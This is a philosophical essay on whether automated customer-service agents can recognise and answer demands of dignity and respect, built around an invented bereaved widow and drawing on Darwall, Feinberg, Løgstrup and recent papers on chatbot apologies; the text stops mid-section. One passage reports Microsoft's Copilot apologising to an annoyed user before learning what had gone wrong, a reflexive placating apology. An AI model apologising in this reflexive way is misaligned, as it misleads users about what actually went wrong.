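# Whether machines can recognise and respond to demands of human dignity and respect

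## What dignity and respect ask for in a customer-service call

Customer service handles people's questions, complaints and changes of circumstance after they have bought something. Human representatives used to do nearly all of this work, but companies now give much of it to automated agents, meaning any system that answers customers in place of a person, from a telephone menu to a chatbot that can alter an account. Most customers want information or their money back. Some have a grievance or are grieving, and also need the company to treat them as people whose claims count. Philosophers discuss this need in terms of dignity and respect. Whether a machine can recognise it and respond properly is an open question.

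Take a widow who told her telephone company that her husband had died. Three weeks later the company charged him a late fee and threatened him with debt collection. She contacts the company again, and an automated agent answers.

She wants the fee cancelled, which is a remedy. She also wants acknowledgement, meaning that the company admits it wronged her by chasing her husband for money after she had told it he was dead. The company can give either one without the other. She would also much rather not explain the death again, though she probably won't say so, since people rarely start a call by listing the questions they don't want to be asked.

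The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. Monbiot (2022), in *Judgement Call*, described how Vodafone refused to cancel an account after his mother's death, when many other companies had made it quick and simple. The Independent's *Vodafone accused of harassing bereaved families over dead peoples’ accounts* reported a wider accusation that the company was pressing families for money they did not owe. Magzter's *'A lack of care' How big firms still fail bereaved customers* follows a woman it calls Ila Stevens, who told her late mother's electricity supplier, E.ON Next, about the death and received two bills demanding payment within seven days. Her mother's insurer, Direct Line, had meanwhile written to the dead woman to thank her for the update. When Stevens complained, Direct Line offered both an acknowledgement and a remedy, in the form of an apology and a goodwill cheque,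 but addressed them to her mother. The charity Marie Curie estimates that more than 680,000 people in the UK struggle with the paperwork of a death each year.

Outside bereavement, too, complainants often want more than money. Sogolytics, which sells survey software, reports figures from an American survey of customer rage in which 36% of complainants wanted their money back, 25% an explanation, 24% an apology and 19% "to be treated with dignity". These are answers to a list of options, so they show what people will tick and rather less about what would have satisfied them. The complaint process can also do damage of its own. Broetzmann and Beinhacker (2025), in *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey*, found that 32% of American customers named emotional stress as a direct result of trying to get a complaint resolved. (Both work for a consultancy that advises companies on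 complaints, and have some interest in the problem looking large.)

The widow's unspoken wish is an ethical demand, a call for a certain response that one person's situation or claim places on another, whether or not anyone puts it into words. Cruse Bereavement Support's *Companies must do more for grieving people during cost of living crisis* describes how companies pass bereaved callers from one employee to the next, so the callers have to repeat each time that a parent or spouse has died. Each employee may have been polite, but the way the companies arranged the calls still failed to meet the callers' ethical demand.

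### Dignity, and how far treatment lives up to it

Dignity is the equal moral standing of every person, which gives others reason to treat them in some ways and not in others. The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that Kant distinguished dignity from price, which depends on how useful something is to somebody. A person's worth does not depend on anyone's needs, and nothing of equal value could replace a person.

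A telephone company has every commercial reason to think about customers in terms of price. It knows what each contract earns, and a widow closing her husband's account will earn it nothing, so any claim she has on its attention must rest on something other than revenue. Some survey data suggest that service may follow money. Broetzmann and Beinhacker found that complainants who call themselves upper class were nearly twice as satisfied with the outcome as everyone else, but they leave open whether richer customers argue better, persist longer or get more effort from companies. Only the last of these would clearly be a failure to treat customers as equals.

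People say both that nobody can lose their dignity and that a company or hospital has just stripped someone of it. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, resolve this apparent contradiction by separating the demands of dignity from its realisation. A person's standing, and the demands it makes on others, never shrink, however badly others treat her or she herself behaves. They say that even mass murderers keep this standing. But dignity can be more or less fully realised in her own conduct, in how others treat her, and in her living conditions. The late fee therefore left the widow's standing unchanged but lowered the realisation of her dignity, since the company treated her as though she had never called.

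The same paper distinguishes violation from neglect. A violation breaks a duty not to harm or hinder a person, and neglect is a failure to give her something she has a claim to. Threatening the household with debt collectors after being told of the death looks like a violation. Failing to admit the mistake is neglect. Making her tell the story again is probably neglect too, although one could fairly call it a harm if it hurts enough.

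This matters for automated service because an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, but Laitinen and colleagues point out that nobody can meet a positive duty that way. A company can train its automated agent never to write an offensive sentence, and the agent may still fail to help the widow.

### Two kinds of respect

Respect is the proper response to dignity, but the word covers two different attitudes. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall separated them in a 1977 paper, *Two Kinds of Respect*, to address a puzzle that Lingle describes in *Rethinking Respect*. If every person has a right to respect simply as a person, how can people also deserve respect, or fail to deserve it, because of what they are like?

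Darwall answered that the two claims are about different kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone for her character or conduct, as a nurse might think well of a colleague who owned up to a serious mistake. People earn it in different amounts and can lose it. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to some fact about a thing or person when deciding how to act. In the moral case, that fact is that someone is a person. A representative shows recognition respect when he finds a caller rude and muddled but still reads the notes on her account before asking her anything.

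The widow wants recognition respect. She does not need anyone at the company to think well of her, so an automated agent that compliments her patience is offering appraisal she did not ask for. Darwall's definition also fits what went wrong rather closely, because the company had a record of her husband's death but gave it no weight in what the billing system did next. Perhaps no employee felt contempt for her, but that does not clear the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that rules and institutional operations can themselves express disrespect. Giving her proper weight would also include accepting that she is entitled to make claims on the company and hold it to them, a standing that Darwall calls second-personal authority in *Value of Autonomy*.

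### What three kinds of automated agent could do for her

A telephone menu plays a list of options and waits for the caller to press a key or say one of a few words. Each choice leads to another list, a recorded message, a simple transaction or a handover to a representative. The menu registers only the widow's keypresses and perhaps the number she is calling from. When she presses 2 for billing, it finds the account, reads out a balance that includes the late fee, and offers to take a card payment.

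Even a crude menu can serve callers well, though. A company might add an option for people reporting or discussing a death, for example. One keypress would then take the caller to trained staff without her having to say anything to a machine. This would work because the designer foresaw callers like her, even though the menu still couldn't recognise who was calling.

A scripted chatbot uses keywords or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to match each typed message to an entry on a fixed list of purposes, each with a prewritten reply or form. If the widow types that the company has charged her husband a late fee and that he died last month, her message fits two entries. The late-fee script contains advice on avoiding fees in future. The bereavement script contains condolences and a request for her husband's name, account number and date of death, some of which she gave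 the company weeks ago. Unless somebody wrote a script for this exact failure, the chatbot can't connect the two halves of her message, so it misses her complaint that the company charged her husband even though it knew he had died.

The newest kind of agent uses a language model, a system trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions and converse. The company links the model to its account systems. To fetch an account's history or reverse a charge, for instance, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model processes before writing its next message.

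The widow's account history might show a call three weeks ago reporting her husband's death, followed by a late fee and a debt-collection letter. A model with access to that history could open by saying that the company knew of his death and should not have sent the letter. It could then reverse the fee and stop the collection process without asking her what happened.

Each of those steps depends on what people have set up beforehand. The company needs a record of the first call, and Davies' *Notes on Bereavement processes* (2025), by a consultancy that reviewed 43 cases, stresses that companies should record and act on any mention of a death in a general service call. The model also needs permission to cancel fees and halt collections. Account ownership can be another obstacle. Cruse Bereavement Support's *Help us call on companies to improve the way they treat bereaved people* describes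 relatives who spent hours trying to get into a loved one's phone account while the company refused because they were not the account holder. A language model working under that rule could describe the widow's situation well but could not resolve it. At best, it could hand her over to a representative with a written summary so that she does not have to begin again.

If the billing software had blocked late fees once the record showed a death, she would have had no reason to call, and that would have served her better than any of these agents. People comparing how well the agents talk can easily overlook this.

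### Whether dignity is too vague to be any use

Some philosophers think that ethics would do better without the word "dignity". Stahl (2023), in *Dignity*, reports two well-known attacks on the concept from debates over medicine. Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that ethicists could drop it with no loss of content, and Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion". Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, make a similar criticism of its use in debates about machines. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses the term six times and never defines it. Writers have invoked dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for old people. They argue that the word often stands in for a more concrete value, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and that the debate would go better if people named that value.

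They also object that if dignity is inviolable, no machine can damage it, so it is unclear what a violation could be. Their own charitable reading is that the victim was treated as if she had no dignity. This is very close to the distinction between the demands of dignity and its realisation, and it seems enough to solve the puzzle.

The complaint about stand-ins is harder to answer. One reply is that people can identify particular violations without a full theory of what dignity is or where it comes from. Stahl gives this some support by noting that the negotiators of human rights documents agreed on dignity despite holding religious, philosophical and merely pragmatic views of it. He also describes a case that anyone can see went badly wrong, even without a theory such as Kant's. In 2017, an employer's automated system dismissed Ibrahim Diallo because of a missed approval. Security staff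 walked him out of the building, and his manager took three weeks to find the cause.

But Stahl draws the opposite conclusion from the case. He argues that the wrong is so obvious that calling it a matter of dignity adds nothing. Agreement also drops quickly when cases are less obvious. For example, British Gas sent Stevens's dead mother bills that began with a cheery "hello", and people could disagree about whether that is an affront or just a template that nobody checked.

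Macklin's test is to delete the word "dignity" and see what is missing. In the widow's case, every instruction a company might give its systems survives the deletion: send no collection letters after notice of a death, admit the error to the person who reported it, don't ask for facts already on file. An engineer could build any of these, but could do very little with an instruction to respect dignity, so the critics are right that specifications don't need the word. But it still explains why the widow has a claim to all of these things even though she is worth nothing to the company as a customer, and it gives a reason to look for demands that nobody has yet written down. The critics could reply that equality serves both purposes, and in this case they may be right, since equal standing is most of what dignity means here.

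### Detecting, acting and respecting

Asking whether a machine can respond to the widow's dignity runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Detecting the demand and acting as it requires are separate abilities. To detect it, a machine would have to pick out, from what the customer writes and what the record holds, that she has a claim to an admission and should not have to go over the death again. The billing rule that blocks late fees would act as the demand requires without detecting anything about her, while a language model might detect the whole demand but have no power to change the account. Tests and service records can do much to settle whether a machine has either ability.

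Whether the act counts as respect is harder to settle, because philosophers disagree about what respect is even between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that behaviour expresses respect only if it comes from acknowledging that the other person rightly calls for it. On this view, a teenager who is courteous to a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car is manipulating them rather than respecting them. Lingle, writing about people, argues that respecting a person's rights can be largely a matter of conduct, with no attitude of respect behind it. If she is right about people, a machine's lack of attitudes would not by itself show that it had failed to treat the widow with respect.

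## The argument that a complaint needs an answer no machine can give

If respect can be largely a matter of conduct, a machine might show it without holding any attitude. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025), by van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, three philosophers at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that conduct is not enough when someone makes a complaint, and that a chatbot can process the widow's complaint but cannot give her the respect she is asking for. The paper also argues that people who talk to a chatbot as though it were their equal fail to respect themselves. Both arguments rest on Stephen Darwall's account of what one person does when making a demand of another.

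### The foot on another's foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will want the pain to stop, and he will see that moving his foot would stop it. But this reason applies to anyone who could relieve the pain, and he just happens to be well placed to do so. You need not even speak to him, since he could learn that you are in pain by noticing you wince.

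Or you could demand that he move. You are then claiming a right against him, and he can accept the reason you give only if he accepts your authority to make the demand. If he accepts that authority, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal because it depends on a relation in which one person can address another and hold him accountable.

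The widow's complaint is a demand. The company had no right to charge the fee after she had reported the death, and it has to answer to her for charging it. She could instead appeal for sympathy by describing the month she has had, and a kind representative might waive the fee. But she would then be relying on his kindness for something the company owed her anyway.

Darwall also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet. The man treats the rule against it as the weightiest reason there is, but denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it. Darwall concludes that the man respects the rule but not the people, because he doesn't recognise their authority to demand anything of him. Software that never charges late fees after a death behaves much as this man does, although it has no view about whether it answers to anyone. Such software would have spared the widow all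 this trouble and left her with nothing to complain about. Its inability to recognise her authority matters only once something has gone wrong and she wants someone to answer for it.

Darwall distinguishes respect for the law from a boxer's respect for his opponent's left jab. A company that refunds only customers who might post about it online respects them in the boxer's way, because it is responding to what they can do to it. It would have no reason to refund a widow who was too tired to make a fuss.

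Darwall defines authority, valid claims, second-personal reasons and accountability in terms of one another. One person has practical authority over another if and only if the other has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid claims and is responsible to her for complying. A valid claim is one that this authority entitles her to make, and a second-personal reason is one that comes from such a claim. Darwall concludes from this circle that nobody can derive a conclusion about authority or accountability from premises that mention neither, such as premises about how desirable an outcome would be. If he is right, a company could prove that its chatbot settles bereavement complaints faster and with less distress than its staff do, and still not have shown that the chatbot is accountable to anyone.

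All this makes a demand depend on who receives it. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains that for Darwall a demand gives someone a reason only if, among other conditions, the speaker has the authority to bind him. When you demand that the man move his foot, you must also assume that he can see that the demand is legitimate and hold himself to it. Someone whose coat is caught in a lift door can press buttons or swear at the door, but she cannot, in this sense, demand that it open.

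Lewis (2019) argues in *The Practical Significance of the Second-Person Relation* that a request also gives a second-personal reason, but a discretionary one, which exists because people often grant others the power to create new reasons for them. If a stranger asks you to swap seats and you refuse because you would rather not, she may be disappointed, but you usually have not wronged her. In polite English, a demand can be phrased as a request. "Could you possibly take that fee off?" sounds like a request even when the fee should never have been charged, and an automated agent that interprets the widow's words literally will treat the cancellation as a favour.

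### Feinberg's world without claims

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970) had already imagined Nowheresville, a society that relies on favours. Its people are as kind as anyone could wish. They obey the law and give to charity, and masters usually reward good servants. But nobody has rights. When two drivers collide, neither has a "right to complain", because drivers owe obedience to the law and nothing to each other. A servant whose good work goes unrewarded does not feel aggrieved, since the reward would have been a gift.

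Feinberg then lets the inhabitants make promises and contracts, but they owe it to God or a sovereign, who holds all the rights, to keep them. Someone who breaks his word to a neighbour has wronged the sovereign and must answer to him. The neighbour has lost something but has no standing to object.

Parts of customer service look rather like this. When a company refunds a wrongful charge "as a gesture of goodwill", the customer gets her money without any admission that it was hers by right. Customer service also has a counterpart to the contract with the absent sovereign. If a company instructs its automated agent to be courteous, an agent that is rude to the widow violates those instructions, but nothing in that arrangement makes it answerable to her. A human representative whose supervisor scores his calls is in a similar position, except that he may also believe he owes her something.

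According to Feinberg, Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. Its inhabitants may use force or trickery to get what they want, but it never occurs to them to demand it as their due. Feinberg illustrates why claiming matters with the example of a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily say sorry to his father, but he hates saying it to his brother. Apologising directly would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong and must answer to when he does.

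According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Feinberg thinks that people who cannot make claims lack self-respect as a result. The lecturer is not convinced, and in further notes asks why the ability to criticise would not be enough. People in Nowheresville can stand up for themselves by telling a neighbour that he has behaved badly. Criticisms and claims both work by putting social pressure on him, since neither can physically stop him leaving rubbish in the yard.

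That is a fair objection to Feinberg, because it separates having rights from having self-respect. But it does little to help a customer arguing with a chatbot, because criticism, like a claim, needs a listener who can feel social pressure. The widow can type that the company's conduct was disgraceful, and the chatbot may well agree with her without feeling any.

### From the complaint to the missing attitude

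Van der Rijt and colleagues build on Darwall's account in their argument about complaints. They also use the idea of a moral attitude, a stance such as regret, concern or respect that a person may hold or may express without holding.

1. A customer who complains of a wrong seeks acknowledgement of it as well as a remedy.
2. Acknowledgement has value only if it is sincere, so whoever gives it must hold the attitude that the words express.
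3. Chatbots hold no moral attitudes.
4. A chatbot therefore cannot give a complainant acknowledgement of any value. It can manage her complaint, but it cannot respect her.

For the widow, this means that a language model could have corrected her account and written a graceful paragraph about the company's failure, and still have given her only half of what she came for. Better wording would not have supplied the rest.

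The argument does not apply to most customer service. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that people can use a chatbot to rebook something or look up information without any harm to their dignity. A customer who moves a flight to Thursday is not asking the airline to recognise a wrong. Parts of the widow's call are just as harmless, and a chatbot could tell her the balance or the date of the next bill.

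This concession fits less easily with Darwall's view. In an interview with 3:AM, *from the second person*, Darwall explains second-personal reasons using the interviewer's own questions. The interviewer expected him to treat the mere fact of being asked as some reason to answer. So even asking a question supposes a listener who can recognise a reason of this kind. If a customer can ask a chatbot about opening hours without supposing this, because typing a question is how one operates it, then the form of her words does not settle what she takes the chatbot to be. She could presumably also type "you should never have charged me this" just to get the fee removed.

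The best reply is probably to look at what the widow wants in return. An apology on a notice would do very little for her, though opening hours are just as useful when they come from a notice on the door. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on the claim that acknowledgement is worthless without sincerity, rather than on the act of addressing a machine.

### Representatives who read from scripts

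No one seems to have published a direct reply to the paper yet. The most obvious objection is that human representatives read from scripts too. A company may write their condolences, time their calls and forbid them to admit fault. A representative at the end of a long shift can say that he is sorry for the widow's loss while thinking about the queue. If only sincere acknowledgement has value, he seems to give her no more than a chatbot would.

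van der Rijt and colleagues reply that a person working like a robot on a helpdesk could still mean what he says. This is true, and it does separate him from a chatbot if chatbots have no attitudes. But it concerns what he could have given her. A widow who puts the phone down after a recited condolence has not received acknowledgement merely because the man reciting it was capable of more.

The reply does better at explaining what she may reasonably do during the call. She can interrupt him and say that she reported the death three weeks ago. He may then stop reading, look at the notes and tell her that it should never have happened. If he carries on with the script instead, she can resent it, because he understood her and ignored her. On Darwall's account, she has addressed her demand to someone who could have taken it up, and the failure is his or his employer's. If she had addressed the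 same demand to a chatbot, she would have been mistaken about what she was talking to.

How much the widow gains from reaching a human representative depends on how much freedom the company gives its staff. A representative who may depart from the script has a real chance of meaning what he says and showing it. One who would lose his bonus for admitting fault has very little chance of doing so, and the widow then loses very little by getting the chatbot instead. Anyone who can respect her can also despise her, disbelieve her or sigh at her, and some callers might gladly give up the chance of respect to avoid that risk.

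### How much of an acknowledgement depends on sincerity

The claim that insincere acknowledgement has no value is attractive for personal wrongs. A friend who apologises only because his wife told him to has not really apologised. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz add in *Chatbot apologies* that a perfunctory apology for a serious harm can itself be an insult. They compare two extremes. A rote apology is an all-purpose formula, such as a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold. A categorical apology, the philosopher Nick Smith's term for the weightiest kind, typically has twelve features.

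Some of Smith's features concern the apology's content and what follows it. The apology gets the facts right, names the particular harm without hiding it behind a smaller one, identifies the principle that makes it wrong, reaches the victim, and comes with redress and reform. A language model connected to the widow's account could do a fair amount of this. Other features require someone to hold an attitude: unconditional regret, sincere intentions, and emotions such as guilt and sorrow. If chatbots hold no attitudes, they can offer none of these.

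Smith also requires the party apologising to be responsible for the wrong. The chatbot doesn't meet this requirement because it had no part in the billing. Neither does a representative who joined the company last week, unless he can apologise on its behalf. Whether the widow is addressing the company through either of them is a separate question.

Magnus and colleagues stress that Smith offers his list of twelve features as an ideal, so an apology can lack some of them and still have value. This weakens the claim that acknowledgement has value only if it is sincere, because Smith treats sincerity as one of several things that give an apology weight.

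They also think chatbots can apologise only by rote. An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, and it requires first-person attitudes that a chatbot does not acquire by repeating first-person sentences from its training text. The speaker must also be able to commit to behaving differently. And chatbots apologise far too readily. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, before finding out what the topic had been. A person who apologised to everyone who seemed annoyed would be smoothing things over, and nobody would learn anything from his apologies about what he had done.

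The last of these failings looks the easiest to repair. A company could let its automated agent apologise only when the record shows an error, and in terms that fit its seriousness. Magnus and colleagues allow that future chatbots might work like this, and that their apologies would then give the user information about the wrong. If the apology includes an admission that the company knew of the death before it charged the fee, and the company stands by it, the widow can show it to a debt collector.

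Acknowledgement seems to have two parts, which the argument conflates. The first is the admission, which can be accurate and useful whether or not anyone feels anything. The second is the regret that the person complaining might hope lies behind it, and that seems to require sincerity. A chatbot's expression of sorrow adds nothing to the admission, and it might make things worse if the person thought about it.

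### Complainants who only want the refund

Many people who complain don't want anyone to feel sorrow. In the American survey of complainants, more people ticked money back than an apology. Magnus and colleagues mention an experiment on failures by service robots in which people with a more practical view of service responded better to compensation, while those who cared about the relationship responded better to an apology. The first premise is therefore wrong about what practical customers want.

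Even if the company owes her an acknowledgement whether or not she cares about it, Feinberg's account of rights lets her decide what to do with that claim. Someone with a claim against another person can press it, keep quiet about it, or release him from it. A customer who takes her refund and declines the apology is using this authority, and no one has slighted her. The company slights her if it makes that choice for her, by sending every complainant to a chatbot on the assumption that they all just want their money. That would be a reason to ask people what they want, or at least to let those who want more than the refund speak to a person.

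### Whether chatbots could hold the attitude after all

The premise that chatbots hold no moral attitudes depends partly on disputes about consciousness and feeling. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by starting from what people owe to machines. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that anything capable of discursive respect, the respect that speakers give one another as partners in a conversation, must also be able to oblige its partner to return it. To do that, it must be vulnerable to the harm that disrespect can cause, such as being made to feel small. The paper concludes that present language models are not vulnerable in this way, so they cannot oblige anyone to respect them in conversation and therefore cannot respect anyone.

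The doubtful step in this argument is from being unable to oblige others to being unable to give respect. The two abilities go together in people, because everyone who can respect others can also suffer from their disrespect, but a machine might be able to give respect without being able to oblige anyone. The step will seem natural to someone who already accepts Darwall's view that authority and accountability are mutual, but someone who thinks respect is mainly a matter of weighing another person's claims properly will want to know why a thing that nobody could hurt could not do that.

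### Criticisms of Darwall's account

Some objections to Darwall's own account matter for the widow's case. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that two of his central claims conflict: that addressing a demand to someone gives him a reason he would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. The telephone company ought not to have charged the widow the fee even if she had never rung back. If her complaint created the company's reason not to charge her, then the company did nothing wrong before she complained, and if the company already had that reason, her complaint did not create it.

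Darwall partly answers this in the 2007 article, where he requires only that someone could address the reason to the agent. On this view, the company had the obligation before the widow complained, because she already had the standing to object. This preserves her claim, but it also makes it less important who answers her complaint. If obligations hold without anyone voicing them, the company can meet many of them without anyone hearing a demand, for example by fixing its billing software. The argument about complaints then applies only to the narrower matter of answering for a wrong after it has happened.

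Lewis raises another difficulty. Philosophers disagree about what a second-person relation is, and their writings leave it unclear whether it needs two actual people, emotional engagement, or attitudes held on both sides. On the account Lewis takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, it needs little more than two speakers who can interpret each other and who recognise this. A language model that works out what the widow means might come close to meeting that condition, if working out her meaning counts as interpreting her. But this would not make the model accountable to her, so the argument of van der Rijt and colleagues needs the more demanding relation that Darwall describes.

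Lewis opens with an example from customer service. A caller is answering recorded questions from a voice-recognition system when she realises that the last question came from a live member of staff. Most people would feel the change at once, and might be embarrassed at having barked "billing" at a person. The example illustrates Darwall's distinction vividly, but it depends on the caller being able to tell whether she is talking to a machine or a person, which a customer typing to a fluent chatbot may not be able to do.

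Even if Darwall is right about demands, dignity may involve more than the authority to make them. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, writing about automated therapy, distinguish personal, social and status aspects of dignity. An automated agent that spares the widow repeating her story may serve her dignity in one respect but fail to give her the recognition that van der Rijt and colleagues have in mind.

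### Caligula's horse

Van der Rijt and colleagues' second conclusion is that customers who treat a chatbot as an equal wrong themselves. Second-personal respect is reciprocal, meaning that each person recognises the other's authority to make claims, and a chatbot cannot return that recognition. According to the abstract of the journal version, *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026), such exchanges are "subtle but significant violations of self-respect", which the paper understands as a duty to respect one's own dignity.

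They compare the machine to the horse of the Roman emperor Caligula, who supposedly meant to make the horse a consul. A senator who greeted it as a colleague and sought its opinion would demean himself. The horse might be a good horse and would have done him no wrong, but he would be treating as his peer something that cannot recognise him as one.

This conclusion is uncomfortable when applied to the widow. Suppose she types "please, I already told you, he died". On this view, she is pleading with something that cannot recognise her claim, and the argument seems to imply that she has failed to respect herself, on top of everything else that has happened to her that month. She surely hasn't if she thinks she is writing to a person, and even if she knows it is a chatbot, it isn't obvious that she has treated it as an equal.

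Her "please" may be pure habit. Arnet (2025), in *Should You Thank Your AI?*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of users were polite to AI systems, and they probably had not all concluded that the systems were their moral equals. Magnus and colleagues cite a psychological theory that people respond to computers with human-like features as social actors, even if they would reject that response on reflection. The senator, by contrast, has to decide to greet the horse, and everyone in the room knows what the greeting is supposed to mean.

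There may be a good reason to be polite to machines. In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu discuss the worry that people who get used to ordering voice assistants about will become ruder and less considerate towards one another. Someone who stays polite for that reason is looking after her own character and attributes no standing to the machine. But Miyahara and Shimizu doubt that such habits carry over from chatbots to people, and note that the evidence is mixed on a similar question, whether violent video games make players violent.

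Another defence is that users are playing make-believe. Magnus and colleagues examine the philosopher Fintan Mallory's version, which suggests that people pretend chatbots make assertions because the pretence is useful. Similarly, a friend might tell you to find Orion's belt and look up from there. Neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky, but you both find the right stars. In the same way, a customer who treats "your balance is £40" as an assertion can learn her balance. Magnus and colleagues argue that the defence fails for apologies, because a customer who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns only about an imaginary character and nothing about the world.

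That is a good reason to doubt that a pretended apology can achieve what a real one does. But it does not support the argument about self-respect. A customer who knows she is pretending has not mistaken the chatbot for her equal, even if the pretence gets her nothing. A child who bows to a teddy bear does not demean himself, and the senator could wink to show that he is pretending too.

Miyahara and Shimizu offer a more forgiving description of the person who really does lose track of the difference. They consider the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who decided in 2022, after months of conversations with a chatbot called LaMDA, that it was sentient, and who thought the company should attend to the chatbot's requests for better treatment. Listening with compassion is normally a virtue, but in their view someone who extends it to anything that produces the right sentences lacks practical wisdom,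 the ability to fit a virtue to the situation. On this account, the person's fault is a lack of discernment, a skill people can learn. Nor does the account fault a customer for being polite to a machine, provided she could step back and notice what she is talking to.

In customer service, though, the customer rarely chose the arrangement. The 2026 abstract warns of growing social pressure to deal with chatbots in this way, and that warning withstands the objections better than the charge against the individual user. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, make a similar point about Replika, a companion chatbot. They locate the risk of dehumanisation in technology that invites or demands emotional engagement it cannot return. On their account, the responsibility would lie with a company that left the widow to plead for her refund with a chatbot it had given a first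 name and a sympathetic manner.

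## Noticing a demand that nobody has stated

The widow says that she has a complaint, but she will probably never mention that she would rather not go over her husband's death again. An automated agent that waits for customers to state their demands will miss this. The Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup (1905–1981) put unspoken demands of this kind at the centre of ethics in his main work, *The Ethical Demand* (1956).

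### One person's life in another's hands

Løgstrup's essay *Humanism and Christianity* (2019, first published in Danish in 1950) starts from the power people have over one another. Løgstrup thinks that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of that person's life in our hands. It may be only a passing mood, or it may decide whether the person flourishes, and we usually don't find out how much depended on us. The ethical demand arises from this power and is a demand to take care of whatever part of the other person's life we hold.

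The telephone company has a fair amount of power over the widow's week, since it can charge her money, take up an afternoon and keep her awake at night. A representative who takes her call has some of that power, and so does whoever wrote the chatbot's script, though that person will never meet her. Løgstrup thought that work often hides such encounters. An author, for example, does not know her readers and can become so absorbed in the rules of her craft that she forgets about them.

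Løgstrup calls the ethical demand silent. Martin explains in *Løgstrup's Unfulfillable Demand* that this means more than an absence of sound. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a Samaritan traveller helps an injured man he finds on the road. If the injured man held up a sign asking for help, the sign would make no noise, but it would still be a request, and Løgstrup distinguishes the ethical demand from any request. The Samaritan would face the same demand if the man were unconscious and expected nothing from anyone.

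Martin argues that an unstated demand comes from the situation as a whole. His example is the film *All Is Lost*, in which a drifting container tears a hole in the yacht of a man sailing alone in the Indian Ocean. The situation demands that he patch the hull, though nobody is there to tell him to. The same hole would demand nothing if the yacht were on its way to the scrapyard. Similarly, the company's late-fee letter calls for an apology when it is sent to the widow but not when it is sent to a man who forgot to pay, and nobody could tell the difference from the letter alone.

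The demand is also one-sided. In *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review of two books of writings by and about Løgstrup, Darwall explains that for Løgstrup the person in need has no right to make the demand, and no rule specifies what it requires. In a phrase Darwall quotes, it "forces us to start afresh in each new situation". Whoever faces the demand has to use their own insight and imagination to work out what would serve the other person. They can get this wrong, because the demand is to look after that person's life, and they can't give it whatever content they like.

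Løgstrup added that nobody can fully meet the demand. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this incoherent, since anyone told "This cannot be done; do it" would be baffled. Martin replies that impossibility makes a command absurd, but not a need. The sailor's hull needs patching whether or not he can patch it. The widow's case is slightly similar, because she should never have received the letter and no one can now unsend it.

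### Why the unspoken wish fits Løgstrup better

On Darwall's account, people put one another under obligations through their authority to make demands as equals. *Levinas, Darwall, and Løgstrup on second-personal ethics* (Stern, 2019) questions this by drawing on Løgstrup and on Thomas Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel. If you advise a friend to take out a pension, his reason for doing so is whatever makes a pension a good idea, whereas if you order him to and have the authority to do so, his reason is that you ordered it. Stern thinks commands supply the wrong kind of reason for ethics. A soldier may do something simply because an officer told him to, but someone who avoids lying only because he was told to has missed what is wrong with lying.

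Stern applies this to Darwall's example of the man standing on your foot. Løgstrup would agree with Darwall that the man's reason to move is more than the badness of pain. But Løgstrup would say the reason comes from your well-being, which now depends on the man, whereas Darwall says it comes from your authority over him.

The widow dreads being asked how and when her husband died. On Løgstrup's account, the company needs to see only that asking will hurt her and that it could avoid asking. On Darwall's account, it would have to look for a claim she could make. She may well have one, since he requires only that someone could voice the claim, and the company did lose track of what she told it. But an account that begins with claims gives little help in finding a claim that the person who holds it hasn't thought of. Some of what would help her also isn't hers by right, such as a representative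 slowing down because she sounds exhausted.

The late fee is different because the widow is owed that money, so Løgstrup's account, in which nobody has any right to demand anything, describes her position badly. Darwall also objects that respecting someone can mean doing what she asks even when it does her no good, as when you light a friend's cigarette. Løgstrup warns against interfering in other people's lives, but Darwall says this is only because interference often leaves them worse off, not because they have authority over their own lives. A company that followed Løgstrup alone might look after the widow attentively and still overrule her whenever it thought it knew better.

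The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas takes a position somewhere between the two. For him, ethics begins when we meet another person's face, meaning her presence as someone who exceeds anything we already believe about her. She stands above us because she judges us and calls us to our obligations, but also below us because she needs what we have. His examples are the biblical stranger, widow and orphan. Stern (2020), in *How is love of the neighbour possible?*, finds that Levinas and Løgstrup both start from a meeting with a vulnerable person who is in one's power. "Bereaved customer" is a sensible label for directing calls, but Levinas's emphasis on the face is a useful reminder that someone who sees only the label overlooks the person.

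### What noticing takes

Løgstrup leaves people to work out what an unstated demand requires through insight, imagination and understanding, which gives little guidance to anyone designing a service or training its staff. Working it out seems to take at least five abilities.

Noticing an unstated demand begins with picking out the fact that matters. A widow's phone account might list a tariff, a handset upgrade due in March, two years of prompt payments, one missed payment, and a note from three weeks ago that reads "caller says husband deceased". The billing department can use most of this, but only the note changes what the company should do next. Because of it, the company should no longer treat the missed payment as a lapse or try to sell her the upgrade.

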